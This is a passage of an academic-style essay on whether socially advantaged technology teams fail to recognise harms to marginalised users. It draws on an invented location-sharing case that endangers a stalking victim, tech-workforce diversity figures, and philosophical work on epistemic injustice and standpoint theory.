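# Social advantage and the recognition of harm in technology-company teams

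## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

The idea that socially advantaged people tend to miss harms to others comes from social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain, share and lose knowledge when they interact. Philosophers such as Miranda Fricker and José Medina hold that this ignorance is common, that it varies with race, class and gender, and that the people who have it often do not notice it. Critics of the technology industry have applied the idea to the teams that build software and AI systems, where a few people make decisions for millions of users. These critics usually also propose giving people from marginalised groups, and experts on those groups' situation, a central part in the work.

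In an invented case, eight people run a messaging app. They add a feature that shows each user's rough location to everyone in that user's contact list, and they switch it on by default because few users open the settings menu. Nobody on the team has ever had a stalker. One of the app's users is a woman who moved across the city to get away from a former partner. His number is still in her phone because they have a child together. After the next update, he can see which neighbourhood she lives in.

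### Four points of failure

The team could have gone wrong here in four quite different ways.

Perhaps nobody imagined the harm. These eight people think of a contact as a friend, a relative or a plumber, and nobody mentioned in any meeting that a contact could also be a threat.

Perhaps somebody did raise the problem and the others did not understand it. For example, a tester says she would not want her ex to see where she is. The team treats this as a personal preference and adds an "off" switch three menus deep. They do not realize that a few weeks of rough locations reveal her home, workplace and school run, or that a man who watches her closely may notice when she turns the feature off and punish her for it.

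A team might understand a report of harm but not believe it. Suppose a worker at a women's refuge writes that two residents' former partners have traced them through the app. The team understands her, but thinks she is exaggerating or that the men found the women some other way.

Or they imagined it, understood it, believed it, and launched anyway, because the feature was good for growth and the date was fixed.

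Only the first three are failures of knowledge. In the fourth, the team knows about the harm and launches anyway, because its priorities are wrong or because the people who objected had too little power. From outside, all four look the same, since the feature goes live and the man finds the woman. A critic therefore can't conclude from a harmful product alone that the team was blind to the harm. The cause also affects the remedy. A colleague who has had a stalker might well correct a failure of imagination, but she can do little about a decision to launch regardless unless she also has the authority to stop it.

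The four overlap somewhat. A manager who would lose a bonus over a delay has a reason not to look closely, and it can be difficult to tell whether the manager does not know or does not care. Disbelief is also not always a fault. Some reports of harm are mistaken, and a team that rejects one after checking it has done its job.

### Position, advantage and two kinds of privilege

A person's *social position* is their place in a society's unequal relations of class, race, gender, disability and the like. *Advantaged* and *marginalised* describe a person's position in one of these relations. A white woman who writes software for a living is advantaged by race and class and marginalised by gender, so whether she counts as advantaged depends on which of these relations the harm in question follows. *Harm* here means a setback to someone's interests (safety, income, health, standing, access to a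 service) that a product causes or makes more likely, whether or not anybody intended it.

A person's social position is only a loose guide to what they have experienced. Stalkers pursue women more often than men, but many women have never had a stalker and some men have. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of women and 5% of men have had one. The chance that a team of eight men includes nobody with that experience is 0.95 to the power of eight, or about 66%. Replacing four of the men with women lowers the chance to about 43%, which is a real improvement but still leaves many balanced teams without first-hand knowledge of the problem.

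Writers in this literature use "privilege" in two nearly opposite senses, which causes needless confusion. Social privilege is the safety, money and credit that come with an advantaged position. *Epistemic privilege* is an advantage in knowing, which standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy, attributes to marginalised people, or at least to those who have worked for it. Someone can therefore write, without contradiction, that the privileged lack epistemic privilege. From here on, "advantaged" means socially privileged.

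### Who holds the technical jobs

Applying the claim to technology companies assumes that the people who build their products come mostly from advantaged positions. The recent numbers on gender are fairly clear. *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (Axios, 2026) used LinkedIn data to report that men took 74% of new US hires into AI roles in 2025, while hires into other occupations split about evenly. Among new "members of technical staff", a title common in AI labs for people who combine research with engineering, the men's share was 82%. Data annotators, who label the examples from which AI systems learn, were about half women. The annotators' median pay was $51,000, compared with $223,000 for the technical staff.

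These are shares of new hires, which LinkedIn calculates from its members' profiles, and they may not match the shares among everyone already in the job. The imbalance is larger among executives. In *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, Burleigh (2026) reports from the same LinkedIn research that women hold 13% of technology-related executive posts at AI companies across 27 countries.

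NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* has some of the newest figures from a large company. In the year to 25 January 2026, women held 17.4% of the chipmaker's technical roles, up from 15.2% two years earlier. Its US staff were 52.6% Asian, 33.2% White, 4.1% Hispanic or Latino and 2.0% Black, and 4.7% reported a disability. Most of these US employees belong to a racial minority in the country, yet nearly all must be well off, so "advantaged" should not be treated as another word for "white".

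If managers drew teams of eight at random from Nvidia's technical staff, about 22% of the teams would contain no woman. If they drew the teams from Nvidia's entire US staff, about 85% would contain no Black member. Managers do not choose teams at random, so these figures are only rough guides to who is in a typical meeting.

Other companies' numbers are older or less detailed. Amazon's US filing for October 2024 lists 159,678 "professionals", a federal job category much broader than technical work, and a third of them are women. Black employees make up 5.6% of the professionals and 34% of the "laborers and helpers", a category that presumably includes most warehouse workers. A company's overall headcount doesn't show that difference. At Google, women were 33.8% of US employees and Black workers 5.7% in the 2024 report (HR Brew, 2025). Since 2020, the share of women among its leaders had risen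 from 26.7% to 32.8%, and the share of Black leaders from 2.6% to 5.1% (Fortune, 2025).

Google stopped publishing diversity reports after that 2024 edition. Google and Microsoft both skipped their 2025 reports, while Amazon, Apple and Nvidia released theirs, according to HR Brew. Microsoft confirmed its decision to ESG Dive (2025), and its communications chief said that stories, videos and "insights" would replace the report. UnHerd (2025) also lists Meta among the companies that have stopped. Nvidia dropped the demographic figures from its annual filing to US regulators but kept them in its sustainability report, according to Governance Intelligence. *DEI in Transition* (2025), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that such disclosures had fallen across large US companies generally, most sharply for the share of women, but did not interpret this as a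 wholesale retreat.

Another source of data may also be lost. Since 1966 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against workplace discrimination, has required larger employers to file yearly counts of their staff by race, gender and job category. Amazon's table is one of these filings. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the counts may push employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Most of the 22 speakers at a hearing in August opposed the plan. One of them, the sociologist Donald Tomaskovic-Devey, had based dozens of articles on the data and warned of "flying blind" (Savage and Olson, 2026, *Researchers, advocates rail against government's efforts to end workforce data collection*).

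So the premise holds for gender, and it holds for race if the question is how few Black and Hispanic people do this work. But the figures don't establish that anyone on these teams fails to recognize harm. They give the number of people in each category, and no company publishes how many of its employees have had to hide from a former partner, for example.

### Three claims of rising strength

The claim that advantaged people miss harms to others can mean at least three things, and a writer can easily argue for a weak version and then draw conclusions that only a stronger one supports.

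- **The difference claim:** on average, advantaged people notice fewer of the harms that fall on a marginalised group than members of that group do.
- **The causal claim:** their social position brings this about.
- **The limit claim:** they cannot overcome it, whatever they read, hear or practise.

Opinion surveys settle none of these, though people often cite them. Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, surveyed people who work on AI systems and found wide agreement that diverse teams make for more ethical AI. In *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 US adults by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, both men and women said that AI development represents men's needs better than women's. These results have other uses, but they measure what people believe about teams and products, and a belief can be common in an industry without anyone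 having tested it.

To test the difference claim, a researcher has to show the same material to people in different positions and compare what they notice. Suppose women reviewers flag the location feature as dangerous more often than men do. The men may be missing a danger, or the women may be flagging too much. The researcher can't tell which from the number of flags, since a reviewer who objects to every feature will never miss a harm. A good test therefore needs an independent record of which features did hurt people, so that the researcher can measure both the share of real harms that each group catches and the share of harmless features that it wrongly flags. The difference claim predicts that advantaged people will catch a smaller share of real harms without a matching reduction in wrong flags. Few studies have such a record. Many use the affected group's judgement as the standard,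 which is sometimes reasonable but comes close to assuming what the study is meant to test.

For some decisions, a company needs only the difference claim. If women do catch more of the dangers in features like this one, the company has reason to put more women on the review, whatever the explanation.

The causal claim needs more evidence, because people in different positions also differ in other ways. The men on the team may be younger, more senior, or closer to the deadline, or they may have trained as engineers while the women trained as designers. Comparing people who do the same job removes some of these rival explanations. Experimenters can't randomly assign gender or a childhood in poverty, but they can randomly assign some of the things that usually come with advantage, such as power over others or a stake in not knowing, and test whether people then notice harm less often. Researchers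 can also compare what people notice before and after their position changes, as when an engineer loses her sight at forty. A mathematical model can show that a proposed mechanism would be enough to produce the ignorance under certain assumptions, but researchers still have to find out whether real people meet those assumptions.

Case histories are the best evidence of where a particular team went wrong, since emails and minutes can show whether anyone raised the danger and what happened next. They are poor evidence of how often social position is to blame. Journalists and scholars write about launches that ended badly, but seldom about an all-male team that realized in the first week that stalkers could misuse a feature and left it out. Without such cases, there is nothing to compare the failures with.

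The limit claim appears in philosophy as the *strong epistemic disadvantage thesis*, which holds that advantaged people face inescapable and important limits on what they can know of others' oppression. A failed training course would do little to support the thesis, because a better course might have worked. But if men who took a course then caught dangers like this one as reliably as women who have lived with them, that would count heavily against the thesis, at least as it applies to spotting harms. Its defenders could answer that the men still do not know what it is like to be afraid of one's own phone. That may well be true, and no test of noticing harms could refute it, but the defenders would then have to argue that a product team needs this further knowledge to leave the feature switched off.

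## How Fricker, Mills and Medina explain the ignorance of the advantaged

Most of this literature starts from Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which is mainly about people who know something and cannot get others to take it in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone specifically as a knower. Charles Mills and José Medina study the same failed exchanges from the listener's side and ask why advantaged people so often end up knowing less.

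### Fricker's two injustices

*Testimonial injustice* happens when prejudice about who a speaker is leads a hearer to give them less credibility than they deserve. Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, of raping a white woman, although the evidence clears him. The jurors' prejudice makes him sound like a liar to them, so they need not decide to disbelieve him.

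People suffer *hermeneutical injustice* ("hermeneutical" means to do with interpretation) when they cannot make sense of an important experience, or cannot make others understand it, because their group had little part in forming the shared concepts. Fricker's best-known case is Carmita Wood, who worked in Cornell University's department of nuclear physics in the 1970s. A professor repeatedly made sexual advances to her. The stress made her ill, and she asked for a transfer and eventually quit. When she applied for unemployment insurance, a claims investigator asked why she had left after eight years. Wood could not describe what had happened and said that her reasons were personal, and the office turned her down. She went to feminist activists, who helped her appeal and planned a meeting where women could speak about such treatment. They then found that they had no word for it, and someone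 suggested "sexual harassment".

According to Fricker, there was no word for harassment because a society gets many of its shared concepts from people in a few kinds of work, such as law, journalism and academia, and they tend to name what happens to themselves and to people they know. Few women held such posts, so the people who could write a statute or a newspaper column rarely learned of an experience that was common among secretaries. Each woman also tended to have the experience alone, and could take it for bad luck or her own fault. The words she did have, such as "flirting", suited the man harassing her better. He lacked the concept of harassment too, but was not harmed by lacking it.

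Fricker calls this exclusion from concept-making *hermeneutical marginalisation*. She holds that no individual commits a hermeneutical injustice, whereas a prejudiced hearer commits a testimonial one. The two injustices can compound each other, since a person who struggles to explain something is easier to disbelieve.

Wood's case now appears in discussions relevant to the messaging app. BroadAgenda published a symposium paper that uses it. The symposium was about coercive control, a pattern of watching, isolating and intimidating a partner. A team unfamiliar with coercive control may well mistake the tester's remark about her ex for a preference about settings.

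Rebecca Mason objected in 2011 that Wood was never confused, since a mystified person would not have asked for a transfer and found feminist lawyers. On Mason's view, the failure lay with the people in power, who would not recognise what Wood was telling them. Owens (2019), in *Assymetric Epistemic Labor as Hermeneutical Injustice*, accepts that Wood understood a good deal but still counts her as a victim of hermeneutical injustice, because she had to work so hard to reach that understanding. In a workplace where everyone knew what harassment was, she might have reported the professor at once and never fallen ill.

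Owens also notices that the two philosophers use different kinds of examples. Mason's come mostly from racial groups, whose members often live among one another and can share concepts. Fricker's come more from women and from gay and transgender people, who live scattered among people without their experience. The only woman on a team of eight is similarly isolated. She may know exactly what worries her about a feature and still have to come up with an explanation by herself, in a meeting, for seven people who have never needed one.

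Fricker has since moved some way towards her critics. Radi (2025) reports in *El giro individualista e ideal en la obra de Miranda Fricker* that Fricker's later work also covers people who understand their own experience well but cannot convey it because too few others use the necessary concepts.

Fricker's two kinds of injustice correspond to two of the four points of failure, when a team does not believe a report and when it does not understand one. They are less useful for explaining why nobody imagined a harm, because both involve someone who is already trying to speak up.

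### Mills, Pohlhaus and Dotson: ignorance that resists correction

In "White Ignorance" (2007), Mills asked instead how white people in a society built on racial inequality could remain so wrong about it. He counted false beliefs as ignorance, as well as the absence of true ones. This ignorance spreads through ordinary social practices, so people who are not white can pick it up too, though their experience gives them more occasions to doubt it. In *What is White Ignorance?*, Martín lists some of these practices: people treat a falsehood ("natives are savages") as common knowledge, learn to distrust witnesses who could correct them, lack the concepts they would need, or have reasons to avoid the subject.

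Martín also collects figures on how wrong people are. Survey respondents in the United States guessed that Black families have $85 in income and $85 in wealth for every $100 that white families have. The true figures were $57.30 for income and $5 for wealth. Asked whether lenders treat Black applicants less fairly, 38% of white Americans and 74% of Black Americans said yes. One analysis of 48 cities found that lenders were 1.8 to 5 times as likely to refuse Black applicants for home loans, after allowing for income and several other factors. This is decent support for the difference claim, because the researchers could compare opinions with records. But these are beliefs about a whole society, and someone who is badly wrong about average wealth may still notice that a particular form will exclude a particular applicant.

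Gaile Pohlhaus (2012) and Kristie Dotson (2012) took up a problem that Mason's objection also raises. If marginalised people often have the concepts they need, a gap in the language cannot fully explain why others fail to understand them.

Radi presents together three philosophers' explanations of the verdict in the Robinson trial. Fricker thinks the jurors' prejudice lowers Robinson's credibility. Medina (2012), in *The Epistemology of Resistance*, thinks the problem is more basic than credibility. Robinson's story requires a white woman who desires a Black man and whose own father has abused her, and because of their culture the jurors can hardly imagine such a woman. Robinson's accuser could not have told the truth about her life in that courtroom either.

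Pohlhaus denies that any concept was missing. Everybody in the courtroom had the concept of innocence, and the defence used it competently, but the jurors refused to apply it to a Black man. Pohlhaus uses the term *wilful hermeneutical ignorance* for cases where people in a dominant position decline to take up concepts, or uses of concepts, that marginalised people have developed and that would help them understand part of the world. Dominant people have a motive to decline, because the concepts in general use already fit their lives and new ones might threaten their advantages. Marginalised people are more likely to notice the gaps and fill them, but they also know how hard it will be to persuade anyone else to use the new concepts.

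Dotson calls the wrong that such a refusal does to the speaker *contributory injustice*. The speaker has adequate concepts, but she cannot contribute what she knows because the hearer keeps using inadequate ones. Fricker had distinguished injustices that a person commits from injustices that belong to a social structure. Contributory injustice is both, because the biased concepts are widely shared but the hearer chose to keep using them.

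The difference matters a great deal to a company in practice. If a team lacks a concept, somebody can explain it, and a good talk from a refuge worker might be enough. A team that refuses the concept may already have heard the talk. Its members may file her next report under "privacy preferences", where they have always put everything about location, and explaining the concept again will not help much. Pohlhaus and Dotson describe this refusal convincingly, but they don't explain how people come to refuse knowledge without noticing.

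### How advantage breeds ignorance, according to Medina

Medina attributes the ignorance of the advantaged to their habits. He argues that an advantaged life tends to produce three *epistemic vices*, or traits that get in the way of knowing things: arrogance, laziness and closed-mindedness. In *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression*, Engelstad (2025) carefully summarises the argument before criticising it.

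People become arrogant when others don't correct them. Others treat members of a social elite as credible by default and so contradict them less. Members of the elite therefore discover fewer of their own mistakes, come to trust their own judgement more, and become even harder to contradict. Medina departs here from Fricker, who counted only a lack of credibility as an injustice because credibility is not a scarce good that one person takes from another. Radi reports Medina's reply that credibility is still comparative, because finding one witness believable means ranking that witness against others. Too much credibility can also do lasting damage to what the person who receives it knows. In the messaging-app case, the lead designer has run the contacts feature for six years, and no one in a meeting has ever told him that he misunderstands what a contact is. He takes their silence as evidence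 that he understands it.

Laziness, the second vice, comes from not needing to know. For a long time, most men knew little about how to run a household, because someone else did it and not knowing did them no harm. A woman who has left a violent man has to learn which apps reveal her location, but none of the eight people on the team has ever had a reason to check.

This second step alone is not specific to advantaged people. Everyone is ignorant of most things they can safely ignore, and this kind of ignorance is easy to correct. If the eight were merely lazy in Medina's sense, a single email from the refuge would fix the problem.

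The third vice, closed-mindedness, explains why it may not. It comes from *needing not to know*. Some knowledge would upset or disadvantage the people who acquired it, such as the knowledge that their comfort depends on other people's hardship. They have a reason to avoid it, and to explain it away if it reaches them. Engelstad adds that closed-mindedness can also arise because people whose beliefs fit the way the world treats them see no need to revise them. On the team, the product manager has reported the location feature to the board as the year's main success, and two of her earlier features work the same way. If the refuge worker is right, all three have put women in danger. When the manager reads the email, the first thing she notices is that it contains no statistics.

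She honestly thinks the evidence is weak and has not decided to stay ignorant, so her case differs from the fourth point of failure, in which a team knows about the harm and launches anyway. Freedman (2024), in *Knowing Better*, argues that philosophers wrongly treat "motivated ignorance" and "wilful ignorance" as the same thing. People can be ignorant of something because they have an incentive not to know it, without choosing to be ignorant.

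The three vices together produce what Medina calls *active ignorance*. Habits, interests and defences keep it in place, and information alone does not cure it. He counts colour-blindness and gender-blindness as forms of it, according to the reading guide for the University at Buffalo's *Social Philosophy* (2021). A team that believes it is being fair by treating all its users the same will see little reason to ask whether women and men run different risks from the same feature.

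People who fail to see a harm may also fail to see that they are the sort of people who would miss it. Medina calls this *meta-blindness*, and it makes their blindness very hard for them to correct themselves. Someone who knows that he is bad at spotting dangers to women can ask a colleague to check his work, but the designer who has heard no complaints in six years sees no reason to ask.

Medina's account describes how social position could cause this ignorance, which supports the previous section's claim that it does. Researchers can test each step separately. For instance, people who are seldom corrected should be overconfident, and people with a stake in a belief should examine the evidence against it more harshly than the evidence for it. But each step depends on a different social relation: the first on who gets deference, the second on who bears the consequences, and the third on who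 profits. In the messaging-app case, for example, the product manager with the strongest motive not to know is a woman.

### Friction and lucidity

Medina's proposed cure is *epistemic friction*, the resistance that one way of seeing things meets from another. A person who has to defend an assumption against someone who does not share it finds out that it was an assumption. But a hostile or one-sided argument can leave everyone more entrenched, so Medina adds two principles. People should acknowledge the viewpoints they encounter and engage with them where they can, even if only to disagree. They should also seek a balance among these viewpoints, so that no single one goes unchecked.

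People at the bottom of a hierarchy meet this friction every day, because what others tell them about the world keeps clashing with what happens to them. Medina thinks this disposes them to the virtues of humility, curiosity and open-mindedness. They are not used to being treated as authorities, so they qualify their beliefs and notice what they don't know. They also have to predict how more powerful people will behave, because their safety may depend on it. Together these virtues make up what he calls *subversive lucidity*, an ability to see what the prevailing view hides. *Meta-lucidity* is an awareness of how one's own and other people's views are limited.

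Barbara Applebaum put a difficulty with this cure to Medina, and Edmonds and Medina (2016) take it up in *Epistemologies of Resistance*. If advantaged people hear others through a distortion they cannot detect, it is unclear why hearing more from others would correct it. For example, the designer could sit through ten interviews with women from the refuge and still conclude that they need a better tutorial.

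Medina's more recent article, *Injustices that Colonize the Mind, Linguistic Activism and Epistemic Decolonization*, gives social movements a large role in overcoming this ignorance. He thinks that people in an unjust society have to unlearn habits before they can learn, and that a movement can force them to do this in a way that a polite conversation cannot. The students who sat down at segregated lunch counters in Greensboro and Nashville in 1960 made it impossible to go on treating segregation as normal, even though they gave white customers very little new information, since everyone knew that the counters were segregated. Medina distinguishes two effects: *epistemic friction*, which makes people aware of a harm that they have carefully ignored, and *affective friction*, which makes them feel indignation about it.

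In the same article, Medina also revises the story about Carmita Wood. He argues that women could express what they were suffering at work, and discuss it with each other, long before anyone said "sexual harassment". People who don't yet have a name for a wrong may use body language, or ordinary words in unusual ways, to signal to each other that they are experiencing it. Many people still ignored or misused the term after it existed. Medina therefore calls the invention of new labels "thin" linguistic activism and wants a "thick" kind, which includes the struggle to be understood both before and after the naming. He seems right, and his argument gives reason to doubt a fairly common hope in companies that adding "stalking" to the list of risks on a review form will by itself change what reviewers see.

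Medina's appeal to movements, though, is an incomplete reply to Applebaum. Protest has changed what many people notice, but it has also made others more resistant, and Medina gives no rule for predicting which will happen. His examples also involve groups much larger than a product team. In a company, someone outside would usually have to create the friction, after the feature had launched.

### Vices on both sides

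In Medina's account, the advantaged have three vices and the marginalised have the three opposite virtues. McGlynn (2019), in *Redrawing the Map*, argues that this account is related to standpoint theory but distinct from it, although Medina presents it as taking in that theory's insights. McGlynn also draws attention to the symmetry between the vices and virtues. The symmetry looks suspiciously neat, since it is not obvious why hardship should produce exactly the reverse of what comfort produces.

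Engelstad argues that it often does not. Psychologists find that many disadvantaged people favour the status quo, and Engelstad explains this with vices that have different causes from Medina's but much the same effects. A person whom others constantly treat as inferior may lose confidence and defer to them too readily, and so hold to the standard view as firmly as a closed-minded executive does. Somebody with two jobs and a sick child may have no energy left to ask why things are as they are, and so accept the first explanation they hear. Engelstad would call this exhaustion rather than laziness, but it limits what the person learns just as much. Fear of reproach can also make people keep quiet about what they have noticed, or stop taking it seriously themselves. Of Medina's three vices, Engelstad treats only arrogance as specific to the advantaged.

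Engelstad then adds a vice that only oppressed people have. *Epistemic hopelessness* is the sense that there is no point in trying to understand one's situation. It differs from soberly judging a situation hopeless, which requires the effort of thinking it through. It also differs from depression, which can affect anyone, because it is a response to a world that really has ignored one's needs. One of Engelstad's examples is the Crow people of North America after the United States confined them to a reservation. Buffalo hunting and ritual warfare had ordered their lives, and without these they had no terms for saying what was wrong with their new life or how it could be better.

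Something similar could happen on a small scale in the stalking case. A woman whose stalker has found her after each of two moves may stop trying to work out how he does it. She would then not write to the company, and the company would count her as a user without complaints.

Medina already grants that oppression can erode a person's intellectual character, so he and Engelstad disagree mainly about how much the resulting vices outweigh the virtues, which neither of them measures. Much of Engelstad's psychological evidence concerns political attitudes and how people rate their own group, but someone can hold a low opinion of her own group and still know which street to avoid at night. Engelstad's criticism is therefore stronger against claims about understanding injustice as a whole than against claims about recognising a specific danger.

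Engelstad still thinks that marginalised people have an advantage, but that they can rely on it only as a group. In one of the paper's examples, a poor single mother blames herself for years, because it is easier and keeps her going. When the child is older and she has time to think, she begins to wonder why nurseries cost so much and why her employer resented every sick day. Whether she ever asks these questions depends partly on luck. In the women's groups of the 1970s, members compared their experiences and could see that what each had taken for a personal failing had happened to most of the others. They needed less explanation to understand one another, could challenge an authority more safely together, and had reason to get the facts right because they meant to act on them. Engelstad concedes that such groups can also fail or make their members overconfident.

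If this is right, a company that hires one woman and expects her to see what the men have missed has misunderstood where the knowledge comes from. She may have it, particularly if she belongs to a group outside work that discusses such things. On her own, she may just as well be tired, unsure of herself, or anxious not to be the person who always brings up stalkers.

### Character or structure

Fricker describes ignorance as a social problem, but when she turns to remedies, she asks individual hearers to be virtuous, which means noticing that a prejudice may be lowering their opinion of a speaker and correcting for it. Radi thinks this undoes much of her diagnosis. People cannot easily find their hidden prejudices by looking inward, and the people who are supposed to correct themselves often gain by not doing so. Radi compares Fricker's virtuous hearer to Baron Münchhausen, who pulled himself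 and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair. The criticism is fair for testimonial injustice but less so for hermeneutical injustice, because Fricker says that groups must act politically to end it.

Radi prefers Medina and Pohlhaus, who acknowledge that people have motives for remaining ignorant. But Engelstad notes McGlynn's criticism that Medina too focuses on the character of individuals. Martín attributes to both Medina and Pohlhaus the "wilful ignorance view", according to which white people stay ignorant to protect their benefits and their good opinion of themselves, and finds that view too narrow.

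One objection is that a motive for being ignorant doesn't explain why people all make the same mistake. A white American who wants to feel comfortable about inequality could believe many unflattering things about Black women. "Timid" would serve as well as "angry", but many people settle on "angry", presumably because they got it from the same films, jokes and conversations. Mills's account covers this, because he holds that most members of a society learn the same faulty ideas from it.

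A second objection counts against Mills as well, at least as Martín reads him. In an invented example, a doctor does not know whether a cancer drug is safe for her Indigenous Latina patient. She reasons well and wants to know, but the drug's effects depend on genes, and the genetic studies have mostly enrolled people of European descent (96% of participants in a 2009 count). She is ignorant because the information does not exist, not because of a vice or a faulty idea. It is missing partly because people of colour find it harder to get into the clinics that recruit for research.

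Martín therefore defines white ignorance as ignorance that arises from a social process that regularly helps to sustain racial domination, partly by producing that ignorance. The paper compares ignorance to a castle whose inhabitants have swords, which correspond to the excuses and evasions of individuals. Soldiers, a moat and walls also protect the inhabitants, and most attackers never get close enough to face their swords.

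The messaging company's testing could also keep evidence of harm from its designers. Suppose the company tests new features on volunteers who have agreed to share their location with the researchers. Women in hiding do not volunteer, so the tests find no problems. A humble, curious and open-minded designer who joins the team next month will read the same results and reach the same conclusion as the arrogant one.

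Any explanation that considers only character has this gap. The structural view has a weakness too. Martín admits that it is so general that others must discover which processes matter in a given case. Martín also offers it as a proposal about how best to define a concept, not as a finding about causes, so it cannot show that test panels do more harm than conceited designers.

Engelstad takes a position between the two, drawing on Jules Holroyd's work on bias. A person's score on a test of unconscious bias tends to change between occasions, so it is unlikely to reflect a character trait, while the average across a group stays fairly stable. Holroyd gives the example of academic philosophy, where most women have been disadvantaged even though most people do not discriminate against women most of the time, so the vice, if it is one, belongs to the profession.

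A company could partly test whether character or structure matters more by changing the people but keeping the procedure, or changing the procedure but keeping the people, and seeing which team catches more harms. Medina's mechanism gives reason to expect that both would matter, because the procedure that stops anyone from contradicting the lead designer in meetings also made him arrogant.

### How far the ignorant are to blame

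Medina does not excuse the ignorance of the advantaged on the grounds that it comes with their upbringing and position. He treats this ignorance as a vice, and vices are habits, which people can change. He therefore does not need the limit claim that the advantaged could never overcome their ignorance. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, warns that some versions of standpoint theory invite the excuse Medina rejects.

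He also doesn't think everyone is equally to blame. According to Engelstad, he holds that responsibility varies with a person's position, the context and whether the person could have done otherwise. He borrows from Iris Marion Young the idea that people share responsibility for an injustice because their actions help to keep it going, even where nobody in particular caused it. The main aim is to find and change what maintains the ignorance, and identifying guilty individuals is secondary.

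This leaves a problem that Heather Battaly has raised for theories of intellectual vice generally, and that Klijnman (2025) tries to solve in *Maintaining Reprehensibility for Epistemic Vice*. Battaly's example is a committed feminist who gives women too little credibility because of an unconscious bias she would reject if she knew of it. If she is responsible for a trait she never chose, a theory of vice has to explain why people are not equally responsible for a poor memory. Medina can point out that a person can do something about a bias, for instance by having colleagues check her judgements, but she has to suspect the bias first, and people with meta-blindness don't suspect theirs.

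His best answer is probably that other people can often act even when she can't. On the messaging-app team, the junior engineer who had never heard of coercive control deserves little blame for missing the danger. The vice-president who had the money for a safety review and had heard about a similar complaint the year before deserves much more, even if she sincerely believed the feature was harmless.

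## Whether marginalised people see these harms better

Medina's idea that hardship can make people more perceptive is related to *standpoint theory*, an older view that people at the bottom of a social order can come to understand parts of it better than the people at the top do. In *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression* (2019), Toole traces this view to Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and Georg Lukács, who held something like it about workers under capitalism. In the 1980s Nancy Hartsock extended it to women, whose unpaid work at home the Marxists had neglected. Sandra Harding applied it to scientific research, and Patricia Hill Collins to Black women, whom she described as "outsiders within".

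Tilton finds four theses in the literature that followed, though not every standpoint theorist accepts all of them. The *situated knowledge thesis* is that what people know depends partly on their place in society. In Toole's more exact version, whether a person is in a position to know some propositions depends on social facts about that person as well as the usual factors, such as evidence and reliability. The *inversion thesis* is that marginalised people are in a better position to know about some matters. The *achievement thesis* is that they have to work for the most valuable part of this advantage. A woman's *perspective* comes with her social position, but she has a feminist *standpoint* only once she understands critically how the oppression of women works. The *methodological imperative* is that researchers should begin at least some of their inquiries from the lives of marginalised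 people.

*Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (Milanovich, 2025) extends a hypothetical example from Toole to show the difference between a perspective and a standpoint. Two students, Elsabeth and Janie, have classes at the top of a tall college building. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair, so she waits for the lift, then waits again for someone to open the classroom door, because her floor has no door buttons. When the college sends out an accessibility survey, she lists what it should fix. Janie replies that things seem fine to her. Milanovich thinks Elsabeth knows more than Janie but does not yet have a standpoint, because she can list the missing buttons without having asked why the college left them out or who else has the same trouble.

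A product team will often need only what Elsabeth already has. A woman in hiding would not need a theory of patriarchy to tell the messaging-app team that the location feature endangers her, though she might need one to explain why the team keeps making this sort of mistake.

### Where an advantage could come from

Tilton collects several explanations of why marginalised people might know more. Each describes a different advantage, and a person can have one without the others.

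Elsabeth's advantage over Janie is mostly that she has more evidence, because she meets the closed door every week and Janie never does. Advantaged people may also get worse evidence, because others behave differently around them. Quill Kukla points out that bigots tend to restrain themselves around people who are not their targets. Marginalised people may also act as others expect because it is safer. Mills quotes a Black American folk poem on this: "Got one mind for white folks to see". A white manager who relies on what Black colleagues tell him may therefore reason quite well but from poor evidence.

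Marginalised people also have an incentive to understand arrangements that harm them, and they sometimes develop concepts that others lack. Toole gives an example from her own life. In her last year at school, a recruiter from a historically Black college came to offer her a scholarship, but when he met her, he handed over a packet and left. Toole, who is light-skinned and biracial, felt that something hurtful had happened but could not say what. Years later she learned the word "colorism", which means treating people of the same race differently according to how dark their skin is. She then understood the recruiter's behaviour, and began to notice how magazines lightened the skin of Black actresses on their covers.

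Finally, marginalised people may take seriously a *hypothesis* that others overlook. Harding's example is the question of whether nature really requires women to do a second day's work at home after a day's paid work. More recently, Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppression can also bring an advantage in emotional life.

The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright thinks none of this should trouble anyone who believes that people learn from experience. In the blog post *Empiricism is a Standpoint Epistemology* (2018), he argues that people with more experience of something will, all else equal, know more about it if they pay attention. Tilton objects that a similar view of Kukla's makes marginalised people experts on marginalisation only in the way that mechanics are experts on cars. Tilton thinks their knowledge has a more particular source.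 Society presses everyone into roles, but people notice the pressure more when the role is demeaning and fits them badly, so they have better evidence that the role is not natural.

Tilton may well be right about that, but the modest version seems to be enough for finding dangers in a product, and it is much easier to defend. It also changes whom a company should ask. If the knowledge comes from experience, the messaging company should look for people who have been stalked and refuge workers who have dealt with hundreds of cases, rather than women in general.

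Standpoint theorists widely reject the claim that marginalised people know better simply because they are marginalised, though critics often attribute it to them. Tilton calls this claim the *automatic privilege thesis*. It is implausible, does not explain how position leads to knowledge, and cannot account for marginalised people who sincerely accept the ideas that keep them down. Milanovich cites the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's example of a woman in rural India who has come to believe, after talking with her community, that her husband's violence is normal. A woman whose partner has always checked her phone might likewise try the location feature and report that it is convenient.

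### Toole's comparison with experts

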